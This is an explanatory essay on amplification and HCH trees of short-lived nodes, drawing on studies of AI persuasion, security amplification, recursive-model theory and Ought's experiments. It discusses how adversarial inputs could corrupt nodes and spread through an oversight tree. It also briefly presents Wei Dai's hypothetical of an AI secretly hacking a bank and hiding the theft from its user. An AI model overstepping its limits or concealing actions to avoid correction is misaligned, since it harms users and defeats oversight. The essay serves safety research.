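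*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns, and moved people's opinions an average of 9.4 points towards the model's assigned position on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

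A parent node in a tree usually reads one answer instead of holding a conversation. The researchers tested a similar case by showing some people a single 200-word message. Conversation moved opinions more than the message did, by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinions by about seven points, in less than a minute of reading.

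Giving the models information about their target, such as the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, added less than half a point on average. A child node that runs for only ten minutes therefore loses little by not having time to study its parent.

Persuasion can also happen without anyone planning it. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues generated at least a dozen replies at each turn and had a second model choose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and the share of inaccurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A parent that gives a dozen nodes the same question and keeps the most convincing answer does much the same thing.

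Newer models have outperformed skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In political conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After ten-minute conversations about a charity, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a model raised it by 21.3 pence.

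One variation helps separate the effect of time from the effect of text. The models normally replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average. The researchers slowed them to one reply every 92 seconds and shortened the replies to about 55 words, to match the debaters. The number of turns hardly changed, so each person read about 350 words instead of 1,900 and spent nearly ten minutes waiting for replies. The models' effect fell by 4.2 points, and they did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

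The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But if persuaders mainly needed more time, the slower conversations should have worked better. They didn't, which suggests that the amount of text matters more. Even so, cutting the text by four-fifths left most of the effect, since the restricted models still matched the coached debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points.

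### What a changed opinion shows

Persuading somebody to view a policy more favorably is much easier than turning them against the people they work for. Christiano defines an *attack* as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, and none of these experiments tested whether messages could do that. The participants were survey volunteers with little at stake, and a node that expected manipulation might resist it better. The experiments also tested people, so they are weak evidence about how easily one model can persuade another.

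Being open to persuasion isn't a flaw in itself. A node that no text could persuade would be useless, because a node has to change its conclusions when its children report something new. Costello and colleagues' model used evidence to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and a good answer should persuade the same way.

Even without an attack, an honest parent node can accept a misleading answer and pass the mistake up the tree. A shift of seven points could easily decide a close choice between two pension schemes.

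The participants were also poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much people felt their partner had made things up. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A parent could send each claim to a separate node for checking, which would add very little work for a large tree. But the parent would need a reason to doubt the claims and enough time to read the results.

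The models' effect on opinion did fade: five to ten months after the political conversations, it had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections but not about decomposition trees, because a misled parent node writes its answer within minutes, before the effect can fade.

### Failures by chance

Christiano also considers nodes that go bad without being manipulated. He supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. The ten-level tree of day-long nodes contains 1.11 billion node-days, so about 1,100 of them would be expected to go bad. About 1,000 of these would be on the bottom level, 100 on the level above, and so on up to a one-in-a-million chance at the top.

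If such urges arise at a constant rate per day of thought, dividing the same amount of thinking into ten-minute nodes doesn't make them rarer, but it does end them sooner. An urge that arises at a random moment has an average of five minutes left in a ten-minute node and twelve hours in a day-long one. Short lifetimes therefore help, although five minutes is enough to write a false answer.

How much harm these nodes do depends on how often parents notice. Suppose each parent independently fails to catch a bad answer with probability p. The expected number of bad answers at the top, including the top node's own, is

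10⁻⁶ × (1 + 10p + (10p)² + … + (10p)⁹)

If parents miss half of the bad answers, about 2.4 are expected to reach the top, compared with 0.00001 if they miss one in ten. Each parent has ten children, so the total levels off as levels are added only if parents catch more than nine bad answers in ten. Otherwise it grows without limit. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives an example with no checking, in which a system that misbehaves 1% of the time makes ten decisions. Any single failure spoils the result, so the whole fails 9.6% of the time.

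*Reliability amplification* means combining several agents that usually behave well into a group that fails less often. The simplest method is to vote. Suppose five copies answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is independently wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong if three, four or five copies are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The group is therefore wrong 5.8% of the time. Voting helps even more when failures are rare. If three copies do the work of each day-long node, the chance that two or more have an urge on the same day is about three in a trillion. Across the whole tree, this takes three times the computation but replaces an expected 1,100 bad nodes with about 0.003 bad majorities.

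Real answers are rarely yes or no, and three good copies may write different but equally good plans. Christiano therefore proposed that three copies discuss the question and each suggest an action. Each copy then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the group picks at random among the suggestions with the most votes. This works only if the good copies can recognise good suggestions better than chance. If they can't, a group with one bad copy picks that copy's suggestion a third of the time. A group of three is about three times as likely to contain a bad copy as a single node is to be bad, so the group does no better than a single node.

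Christiano noted two further weaknesses. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others may persuade them, and the discussion leaves each copy less time to think. The second weakness is severe for a ten-minute node, which would need four minutes to read two colleagues' 500-word proposals.

### One argument that works on every copy

Voting also fails when the copies make the same mistake. If an argument convinces one copy of a person to sabotage the work, it will probably convince ten copies who read it. Suppose each copy is still wrong 20% of the time, but 5% of questions mislead every copy and the remaining mistakes are independent. Five copies then produce a wrong majority 7.9% of the time, and adding more voters cannot bring this below 5%.

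Shared mistakes may be common even without a manipulator. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that safety research done by AI agents will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if no agent is deliberately sabotaging it. The argument applies to tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If all the voters are prone to the same error, a unanimous vote is weak evidence that the answer is right.

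Using different models might help. The talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes an algorithm that combines models so that only one of them has to be safe. The algorithm sometimes abstains, and how often it may do so depends on how much the models differ. Combining identical models would avoid abstentions, but an input that corrupted one would corrupt them all, leaving no safe model.

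Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes an input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, that turns one node against the system. That node can then pass the input on to other nodes. The risk grows with the tree's size because a larger tree has more nodes that might be the first to fail.

### Security amplification

In *Security amplification*, Christiano proposes a defense against attacks that work on every copy. He aims to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members by never showing any member something complicated enough to contain an attack.

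This needs a measure of complexity. Christiano imagines a well-meaning person who picks questions at random, using a mixture of strategies. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q, the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in a thousand picks has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a billion has about 30. Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition and expected to find a better one.

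The plan depends on whether the basic questions, which the tree doesn't break down any further, are simpler than the simplest attack on a single person. If they are, the tree can divide a dangerous input into pieces that are each too simple to be dangerous, so the simplest attack on the group is more complex than the simplest attack on a person. Designers could repeat the process with groups in place of people until no attack was simple enough for anyone to find.

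For this to work, sub-questions have to be simpler than the questions they come from. In Christiano's set-up, the imaginary person spends half the time picking a question at random and then picking one of its sub-questions. If each question has N sub-questions, a sub-question Q′ that could come from any of the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on has a probability of at least

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

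Suppose N is 16 and each of the larger questions has a probability of one in a billion, which is a complexity of about 30 bits. If Q′ could come from only one of them, the formula gives it a probability of at least one in 32 billion, or a complexity of at most about 35 bits, so Q′ might be more complex than its parent question. If Q′ could come from 32 of them, its complexity is at most about 30 bits, and if it could come from 1,024, at most about 25.

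A sub-question therefore becomes simpler by revealing less about the original question. For example, "When did this event happen?" could help answer whether the event contributed to the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. With 16 sub-questions per question, each has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. If a parent copies the whole question into every sub-question, decomposition adds no security.

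Christiano also guessed how many possible inputs a node could safely face. Someone who invents and tries a possible attack every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, can test about 200,000 in a year, so ten people can test two million. He suspected that if they focused on promising ideas, they would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as by random search. He therefore thought it feasible to check the equivalent of 100 million random questions, and he would be surprised if this turned up an attack on a careful person. He felt fairly safe with 10⁸ possible inputs and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, but he didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

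### High- and low-bandwidth nodes

These numbers describe a node very different from the helpful person with fifteen minutes. Saunders calls that person a *high-bandwidth* overseer, who may look at as much of the input as time allows. A *low-bandwidth* node may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set, including both its question and the answers it receives. It can forward other material to new nodes but can't look at it.

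*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* translates Christiano's two numbers into amounts of material:

| Type of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary phrases from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

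This paragraph is too long for a low-bandwidth node to read. Even the question "Which of these two pension schemes is safer for a man of 45?" has 13 words, which exceeds the safer of the two limits.

Saunders infers from the fixed set of inputs that the person could be replaced with a lookup table recording their response to every possible input. Anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a task should therefore doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth people could do it. With 10⁸ inputs at ten minutes each, filling the table would take about 8,300 working years, which is an enormous amount of work but not impossible. With 10³⁰ inputs, it would be impossible.

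Saunders warns readers against crediting either design with the other's advantages. People find it plausible that a crowd of sensible helpers with fifteen minutes each could solve hard problems safely, but those helpers are high-bandwidth, and the version Christiano thought most likely to be secure is low-bandwidth. Christiano thought high-bandwidth nodes might still be usable if developers could make the final distilled model safe in the worst case, even though the people who trained it were open to attack.

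### Whether the time limit protects anything

A person who reads 250 words a minute can read 2,500 in ten minutes, 250 times the ten words in the table. A timer alone would have to stop them after 2.4 seconds to keep them to ten words, or after about nine seconds to keep them to 38. A ten-minute limit is therefore much too loose to limit input. For a language model, a cap on the tokens it writes may not restrict its reading at all.

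The lookup table shows that a strict limit on input protects against attacks even without a limit on time. The people writing it could spend a year on each entry and consult colleagues. Nobody could attack the finished table with a new argument, because it has no entry for one. Extra time spent preparing the answers makes this protection stronger.

A time limit shortens the effect of a random urge and stops a persuader from working on the same person for a week. But it also gives the target less time to check a claim, ask a colleague or notice that somebody has chosen the photos. It may do more harm than good against an outsider with a well-prepared document.

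Even a strict limit on input protects only individual nodes, because the tree as a whole could still carry out a harmful program that somebody hid in the input. ARC, a research group that works on explaining neural networks, similarly argues that when a network is split into simple parts, each part must be harmless and the parts must also be unable to coordinate towards a bad outcome.

Commenters on Saunders's post discussed using a high-bandwidth tree just once, to design the low-bandwidth nodes. A tree of 10¹⁵ nodes might finish the design before anything went wrong, while one of 10²⁰ would probably encounter an attack. But if the high-bandwidth tree were corrupted, its design could include the attack and corrupt the people who tried to check it.

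### Losing the judgement that people were meant to supply

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, argues that restricting nodes to low bandwidth removes the main reason for using people. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), he compares being helpful to translating. A good translator can't write down everything they know, and can use much of it only when they see a whole sentence in context. He thinks the same is true of knowing how to help someone while leaving them in control. People draw on a lifetime of experience to guess what a request means, what the user would object to and how to balance competing concerns. They can't do this if they see only a few words at a time.

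Wei Dai argued that the result would be a literal-minded tree that misreads ambiguous requests without realising it. The tree might try to learn what it lacked from people outside it, but the same problem would return. Large pieces of text could corrupt those people, and small pieces would lose the knowledge the tree was trying to learn.

Wei Dai's example is a user who asks for help making money, and an AI that secretly hacks a bank because it doesn't know this would violate the user's morals. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence that was easy enough to avoid. He said the AI would be incorrigible only if it did something like hiding the theft because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. Wei Dai later added a note to his post saying that he had used "corrigible" differently from Christiano.

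This addresses the concern about bad intentions but not the one about poor judgement. Christiano agreed that a small set of basic questions could not let nodes reliably detect ambiguity. He hoped to find a set that avoided harmful kinds of optimisation from the start and became better at understanding users as the tree grew. Wei Dai asked why designers would need people at all if those people only carried out an explicit procedure on small inputs. Christiano answered that amplification and distillation could make it practical to use a procedure that was far too slow to run directly, and that people could still express much more with small inputs than a programmer could write by hand.

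A commenter, William, suggested that safety researchers could spend a long time preparing the nodes to recognise ambiguous requests, so that nobody had to work everything out in fifteen minutes. He thought nodes with plenty of information might be competent but open to corruption, while tightly restricted nodes might be well-intentioned but not competent enough. He was unsure whether any level of restriction in between would provide enough competence and good intentions together.

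## What short-lived nodes can compute in principle

How competent a node can be under a time limit depends first on how much it can read. The limit is set in minutes, but a hard problem usually arrives as text, so we need to estimate how many words a node can read in that time.

### Reading a book in ten-minute pieces

At 250 words a minute, a person reads 2,500 words in ten minutes, so a 100,000-word book needs 40 readers with ten minutes each. If each returns a 100-word summary, their parent needs 16 minutes to read all 4,000 words. The tree therefore needs another layer, in which two nodes each read 20 summaries and send a shorter one to the top.

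Even this count allows the first readers no time to write. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to write 100 words, which leaves time to read only 1,875. The book then needs 54 first readers, three middle nodes and one top node. Each extra layer lets the tree cover up to 18 times as much text, because each middle node condenses 18 summaries into one. A library of a billion words, equal to 10,000 such books, therefore needs six layers instead of three.

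But the top node reads only 300 words about the book, which is enough to say what the book is about but not to answer a question that depends on details from different chapters. In a detective novel, the person who reads chapter two may leave a muddy boot out of the summary because nothing in that chapter shows that it matters. The top node can send out a second round of questions about boots, but only if something suggests that boots are relevant.

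The crudest way around this is to compare every pair of passages, with one node for each pair. Both passages have to fit into a node's 1,875 words, so the tree cuts the book into 107 pieces and uses 5,671 nodes. If the solution depends on three passages at once, the pieces must be shorter still, and the tree needs 669,920 nodes. A large tree can do this, but the number of nodes rises steeply with the number of details that must fit in one node together.

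A language model with a million-token local context could read the whole book at once. For models, the arithmetic matters only if designers limit what a node reads as well as what it writes.

### Call and return

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved how much a tree of language-model nodes can compute when each node has a limited local context. In their design, a model can write a *call* that contains a sub-question. The software then pauses the model's current context (the parent) and opens a new one (the child) containing only the sub-question. The model works there, perhaps making further calls, until it writes a *return* with an answer. The software then deletes the child context, adds the answer to the parent context and lets the model continue from there. This design is close to weak HCH with a model in place of Hugh.

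*Local space* is the length of the longest context, and *global space* is the total length of all the contexts open at one moment. If 1,000 open contexts hold 50 tokens each, the local space is 50 and the global space is 50,000. Only the active context has to fit within the model's attention, because the software can store the paused ones elsewhere. In the main proof, each node makes only a few calls and writes little between them, so a limit on local space also limits a node's lifetime in tokens.

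The central theorem holds for any local space S that is at least as long as the question:

TIME(2^O(S)) ⊆ RM(O(S), ∞, ∞)

The left side is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S. The right side is the set of problems that a recursive model can solve if no context exceeds a fixed multiple of S, with no limit on the number of levels or total tokens. Without recursion, a model with context S can carry out about S steps of computation, and no more than roughly S². Ignoring constant factors, a context of 100 tokens allows between 100 and 10,000 steps without recursion and about 10³⁰ with it.

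The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. Suppose a node receives the question "Which symbol is in cell 7 at step 1,000?" It first asks another node where the head was at step 999. If the head was somewhere else, cell 7 has not changed, so the node asks which symbol was in cell 7 at step 999 and returns the answer. If the head was on cell 7, the node asks for the machine's state and the symbol the head was reading, looks up the rule, and returns the new symbol the rule specifies.

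Every such chain of questions leads back to step 0, where the answer is in the original input. A node needs only the input, a step number and a cell number, not the whole tape. Even a step number of a billion takes only 30 binary digits.

This result depends on deep recursion. Yang and colleagues also proved that with any fixed number of levels of calls, a recursive model can do no more than the best methods that work in a single context. One such method is to summarise the work so far, delete it and continue from the summary, which is what a relay does. A relay can run for a very long time, but everything it still needs has to fit in the note, and a 500-word note can't hold the contents of a billion cells. The deep tree avoids this limit by recomputing each cell whenever its value is needed.

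Yang and colleagues considered systems with more elaborate software around the model, including several models, tools and controllers, and found that none could solve a larger class of problems within the same local space and depth.

### The cost of short contexts

The theorem assumes that every node can read the entire question. Recursion does not shorten the text a call has to read, so if the answer is one sentence in a long document, some call still has to find that sentence. The theorem therefore does not apply to a ten-minute reader given the 100,000-word book, which is 40 times as long as what they can read in that time.

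The decomposition can also be extremely deep. Simulating a billion steps may take a chain of about a billion nodes, each waiting for the next one's answer. If each node were a person who spent one minute before passing on a question, the last person would receive a question after about 1,900 years.

Repeated work is a bigger problem, because in the Turing-machine proof several nodes make separate calls about the same earlier step, and each call starts its own chain of further calls. By Yang and colleagues' bound, the number of calls can grow about fourfold with each step of the computation. Ten steps could then take about a million calls, and 100 steps about 10⁶⁰, more than any physical system could make.

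Saving each answer and reusing it brings the running time back down to an exponential in S. But the saved answers are carried state that any node in the tree may read, and the basic design does not include them. To get the computing power the theorem describes in a feasible running time, a builder has to add a shared store, which is also one of the easier ways for a goal to spread.

The theorem also assumes that nodes make no mistakes. If each node is right 99.99% of the time, a computation that needs 10,000 correct answers succeeds about 37% of the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors may accumulate, as they also do in a single long transcript. They think recursion has a partial advantage because deleting a child's reasoning stops its intermediate errors from affecting other nodes, but a wrong final answer still reaches the parent.

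### Logic puzzles and small Go boards

Yang and colleagues tested the design on two kinds of search. The first used logic puzzles in which a model has to decide whether any set of choices satisfies every condition. In one puzzle, several scientists are deciding whether to join a project, and the conditions require Alice and Carol to make the same choice but also require exactly one of them to join.

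The top node guesses that Alice joins and calls a child to explore that case. The child finds a contradiction and returns "No". The top node then tries the case where Alice stays out, which also fails, so the puzzle has no solution. Each node handles one guess, and every node has access to the original puzzle.

The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on worked examples of this procedure, using only easy and medium puzzles. It answered 98% of new easy puzzles correctly, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, scored 88%, 65% and 51%. The comparison favors recursion because the larger model was only prompted, not trained on the procedure. The score on hard puzzles is also modest and is based on 100 puzzles.

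The second experiment is a better test of recursion. Yang and colleagues trained three small models of the same size to work out whether the player to move could force a win in Go on a 4×4 board. All three trained on the same positions, and an exact solver supplied the correct search for each one. One model learned to write the search as a single transcript, another to erase finished parts and keep summaries, and the third to use calls and returns.

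| Format of the search | Whole search correct, familiar lengths | Whole search correct, longer searches | Longest context in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single transcript | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| Single context with summaries | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Calls and returns | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

The first two columns give the share of positions on which the model predicted every token of the search, given the correct text up to that point, so they don't measure how errors build up when a model runs on its own. In a separate test, the models ran the whole search themselves on positions of familiar length. The recursive model produced a valid search with the right answer in 96.9% of cases, compared with 90.6% for summaries and 81.6% for the single transcript.

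Node length plausibly explains the results on longer searches. The recursive training examples averaged about 35 contexts of 29 tokens each, while the longer test examples averaged 316 contexts of 31 tokens each. The tree was nine times as large, but each node's task was still much like those in training. The single transcript grew to ten times its usual length.

Nodes that handle about 30 tokens each can therefore carry out a long search. But the solver had already decided how to divide the work, and the models only learned to follow that division.

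### Weak and strong HCH

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar result for trees of people. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he argues that weak HCH can solve any problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in 2^p(n) steps, where n is the length of the question and p is a polynomial such as n² or n³. Roughly, a tree "accesses" a class if, for each problem in the class, the people could follow some procedure that makes the tree answer correctly.

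Hubinger had previously proved this only for PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger. Yang and colleagues' results show the same gap when contexts are polynomial in length, since a fixed number of levels gives PSPACE and unlimited depth gives EXP. The ten-level tree that cousin_it proposed would therefore be limited to PSPACE, however many questions each node asked.

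Strong HCH has no such limit, because its nodes share an external memory. One node can read a symbol from that memory, change it according to a rule and pass the next node the position to continue from. With unlimited memory and enough nodes, the tree can solve any problem that a computer can solve. Yang and colleagues' upper limit covers tools that compute a fixed function of their input, so it does not apply to a shared memory, which can return different results for the same input at different times.

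Strong HCH is the more powerful scheme by this measure, but the measure doesn't account for the resources a computation needs. A problem in EXP may take longer than the age of the universe to solve, and neither complexity class shows how a tree of ten-minute nodes would compare with a capable person on a practical problem.

### Running a program without understanding it

We also learn little from the proofs about whether the nodes think. A person in the Turing-machine tree looks up rules and copies symbols. The tree can play chess by running a chess engine, even if nobody in it knows the rules of the game, and it can run an AI with goals of its own in the same way. This is a pure case of Yudkowsky's Chinese Room Bureaucracy, and a theorem about what the tree can compute doesn't show that the people's good intentions affect the result.

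Someone also has to supply the program. The theorem guarantees that nodes could carry out a procedure for curing a disease if one exists and fits the time bound, but it doesn't show how a group of ten-minute workers would discover that procedure.

Christiano has tried to define what a tree would need beyond the ability to run programs. He calls a system *universal* if it knows at least as much as any program of a given complexity, in the sense that it understands whatever the program has worked out. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he compares the beliefs of the two from the viewpoint of an outside observer. Let E be the observer's expectation, E₁ the system's and E₂ the program's. The system dominates the program if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

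E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Suppose a tree puts the chance of rain at 30% and a forecasting program puts it at 60%. If the tree dominates the program, an observer who sees both numbers still puts the chance at 30%, because the tree's estimate already reflects everything useful in the program's forecast. A universal tree would dominate every program in this way, with a budget that may grow with the program's complexity.

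Christiano gives the example of a program that predicts poker games using the rules of poker and an assumption that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies. A tree of nodes might follow each deduction, check how well the assumption explains past games, and adopt it if it does well. A harder case is a program that simulates every atom in a room containing Alice and Bob. It may predict correctly what Alice will say, but the nodes would have to work out which atoms correspond to her intentions. They could search for a theory that connects the atoms to the intentions, but this may take far more work than running the simulation.

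Christiano thinks the safety of his scheme largely depends on HCH being universal, because a program could not easily hide a plan from a universal HCH. He does not prove that any tree is universal, and he thinks none of the practical designs he lists is plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

### Hessian-free optimisation in a day

Yudkowsky gives a concrete case of this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. The nodes are copies of a smart agent who knows only arithmetic. Each copy runs for at most one day in total, in which it can get as far as understanding algebra. Yudkowsky asks how a system of these agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks, without just operating a machine that does the thinking for them.

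Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce an error. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its error is 3w². The slope of the error is 6 at w = 1 and 6.06 at w = 1.01, so it changes at a rate of (6.06 − 6)/0.01 = 6. Dividing the slope at w = 1 by this rate gives 6/6 = 1. Subtracting that from w gives w = 0, so a single step reaches the minimum.

With a million weights, the table of these rates of change, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries, which is too many to write down. The Hessian-free method avoids writing out the table. It uses the same subtraction to find how the slopes change in one direction at a time, and combines several of these results into a good step.

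Running the method is easy to split up, because a node who knows only arithmetic could do the subtraction and the division if sent the numbers. But inventing it requires somebody to see that the table matters, that it is too big, and that a few well-chosen directions can replace it. Yudkowsky chose the example because he thought no everyday comparison could convey the method well enough for engineering work. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no similar picture for this method and doubted that someone without calculus would come up with one. He compared the nodes to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

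A relay might seem to solve the problem, since each agent could leave better lessons for the next. But if an agent has a lifetime T and needs time K to catch up with the existing work, only T − K remains for new work. Completing W hours of new work takes

W / (T − K)

agents. With an eight-hour day and four hours of catching up, 1,000 hours of progress take 250 agents. If catching up takes seven and a half hours, they take 2,000. At eight hours, no number of agents is enough. In Yudkowsky's example, algebra alone uses up the day, so an agent who has to learn everything in order never gets to calculus.

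Christiano disputes that any single agent has to learn everything. He argues that if people can write a theory down formally, they can also split it among several people. One person can be responsible for one condition the theory must satisfy, another for a second, and a third can reason about whatever satisfies both. He thinks intuition mainly helps people quickly reach conclusions they could also derive slowly from the formal rules, and that a large tree doesn't need the speed.

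This reply is strong for knowledge that people have already formalised. An agent who has never studied calculus can apply the rule that the slope of x³ is 3x², and can ask others to check it. The reply is weaker when someone must first invent the rule. Christiano has suggested that a tree could replace a flash of insight with a search through many candidate ideas, provided its nodes can evaluate each candidate safely. A one-day agent would then have to recognise a good idea that it could not have thought of, which is often easier than thinking of it but not always possible.

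Yudkowsky also questioned whether more thinking must keep improving the answer. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could keep improving because every game ends in a win or a loss. He imagined a Go-playing network that chooses slightly better moves when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Repeatedly training a new network to copy the previous one's longer runs would eventually stop helping, and nobody could tell that it had stopped without an outside score. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He thought people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had little time.

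### From no calculus to general relativity

Christiano is optimistic enough to estimate that a ten-level tree of one-day nodes might get from no calculus to general relativity. The tree would do roughly three million person-years of thinking, equivalent to 12,000 people thinking round the clock for 250 years. Physicists took about that long to get from the first work on calculus to Einstein's theory, so the amount of thought is not obviously too small. But those physicists each had decades to develop a feel for the subject, and they could run experiments.

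Christiano allowed references to long documents, which would help with much of the mathematics. In four dimensions, the object that describes the curvature of space and time has 256 components, and different nodes could compute different components without seeing the rest. It is harder to say which node would first suggest that gravity is curvature. No reply appears under the post to cousin_it's question about how the people in the tree would spend their day. Without one, the estimate is an expert's guess with little argument behind it.

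### Skills that nobody can split

Some knowledge never becomes a theory that people can write down and divide among themselves. Wei Dai's translator, for example, may have learned from thousands of sentences and their translations, and can use that skill only when reading the same kind of text. A tree that gives each translator three words of a sentence can't use the skill.

The example applies most directly to low-bandwidth nodes, which may see only about ten words. A translator with ten minutes can easily read a page, but the same problem arises at a larger scale. A joke in a novel may depend on a phrase from 200 pages earlier, and a doctor may recognise a rare disease from the pattern of a patient's whole history, which would take an hour to read. The translator or doctor could do the job in one sitting, while a tree of equally skilled experts with ten minutes each might do it worse.

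Christiano accepts that a tree can recover such a skill only by learning it again. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he argues that this need not defeat the proposal. The nodes could study examples of French and English, test hypotheses about grammar, and gradually build a written method of translation. He says the important question is whether a tree never trained in a task could still become arbitrarily good at it, given the same data from the world.

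That standard is reasonable for a tree with unlimited resources but hard to meet in practice. Linguists have worked on explicit rules for translation for decades, and a fluent speaker still knows a great deal that no rulebook contains. The tree might also need far more examples than the translator did.

The loss also complicates Christiano's definition of universality. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he notes that a strict limit on what a person sees removes any know-how they can use only on larger inputs. A tree of people under this limit then knows less than one of them would without it, so the tree cannot be universal from the unrestricted person's point of view. Designers could instead judge the tree from the point of view of someone with the same restrictions, but they would then have to show that this point of view is good enough to rely on, which Christiano calls subtle.

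### Is there a minimum lifetime?

If some skills and ideas take a single node a certain amount of time to develop, there may be a node lifetime below which a tree cannot do everything that a tree with longer-lived nodes can. Commenting on the definition of HCH, Harth thought it unclear whether there is any person whose tree would be superintelligent if each node had an hour.

The commenter who feared that ten-minute scientists would become "human transistors" discussed with Christiano where such a threshold might lie. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who each thought for a week, one after another, could really fail to match one scientist who thought for a year. The commenter conceded that they could probably match it, with about 1,900 times as much total thinking time. But the commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week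 without becoming transistors, even with almost 10,000 times as much total time.

The commenter guessed that learning what everybody else had found might take a day or two. A scientist with a week would still have most of it left for new work, but one with ten minutes would run out of time before catching up. Christiano's reply about distributing knowledge addresses this step. If a scientist needs only a small part of what the others know, catching up might take three minutes.

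Another commenter doubted that the parts would be small enough. In some mathematical procedures, everything that matters fits in one compact table, which a worker can update and hand on. The commenter argued that creative science often depends on a wide range of earlier results and failed attempts, which might take a new scientist the whole week to absorb. Branches of an investigation also inform one another, whereas a simple tree passes messages only up and down. Christiano answered that a node could rerun another branch whenever it needed the result. He granted that this would be very wasteful but did not think it mattered much, because distillation would train a model to produce the answers without running the whole tree.

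The threshold also depends on the tree's task. Copying symbols according to a rule takes a person a minute or less. Combining two 100-word summaries into one takes about 3.3 minutes at the reading and typing speeds used above, so a tree of workers who each have three minutes could not condense a book this way, however many workers it had. Understanding a new branch of mathematics may take weeks, unless someone finds a way to divide the work into shorter tasks.

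For safety, the gap between these thresholds matters more than any one of them. Even if the nodes' lives were shortened, a tree could still run programs that its nodes cannot judge, as long as they could follow the rules. Longer lives might let the nodes understand the work, but would sacrifice the protection that short lives were meant to give.

Christiano believed that experiments could settle much of this. In 2018, he said there was a good chance that people could learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without acting as transistors, and in that case he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. For hard tasks, he expected only partial runs, in which people might carry out some parts in full and leave others as stubs, expanding a stub only when somebody challenged it. Two years later, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared.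 Christiano said he thought not, and that progress on easier questions had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

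## Experiments with people who had minutes each

Many of the demonstrations Christiano hoped for were supposed to come from Ought, which he also donated to. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought recruited people to act as nodes, limited how long each could work or how much each could read, and studied what they could do together. This is probably the closest anyone has come to running a tree of people who each work only briefly.

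The experiments were small compared with the trees that theorists discuss. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a hypothetical person who has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies with 15 minutes each. Together they would do about 25 hours of work. If every copy could delegate to 100 more, the total would be about 2,500 hours. Ought (2018) reports about 100 participant-hours of experiments in the second half of that year, enough for four of the 25-hour trees.

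### Ninety seconds per question

Half of those hours went into Mosaic, a web application for building question trees. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each participant saw one workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds.

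A person who reads 250 words a minute and types 40 can read 200 words and write 28 in 90 seconds. Reading a 600-word passage would take them nearly two and a half minutes, so they would have to answer from fragments and other people's replies.

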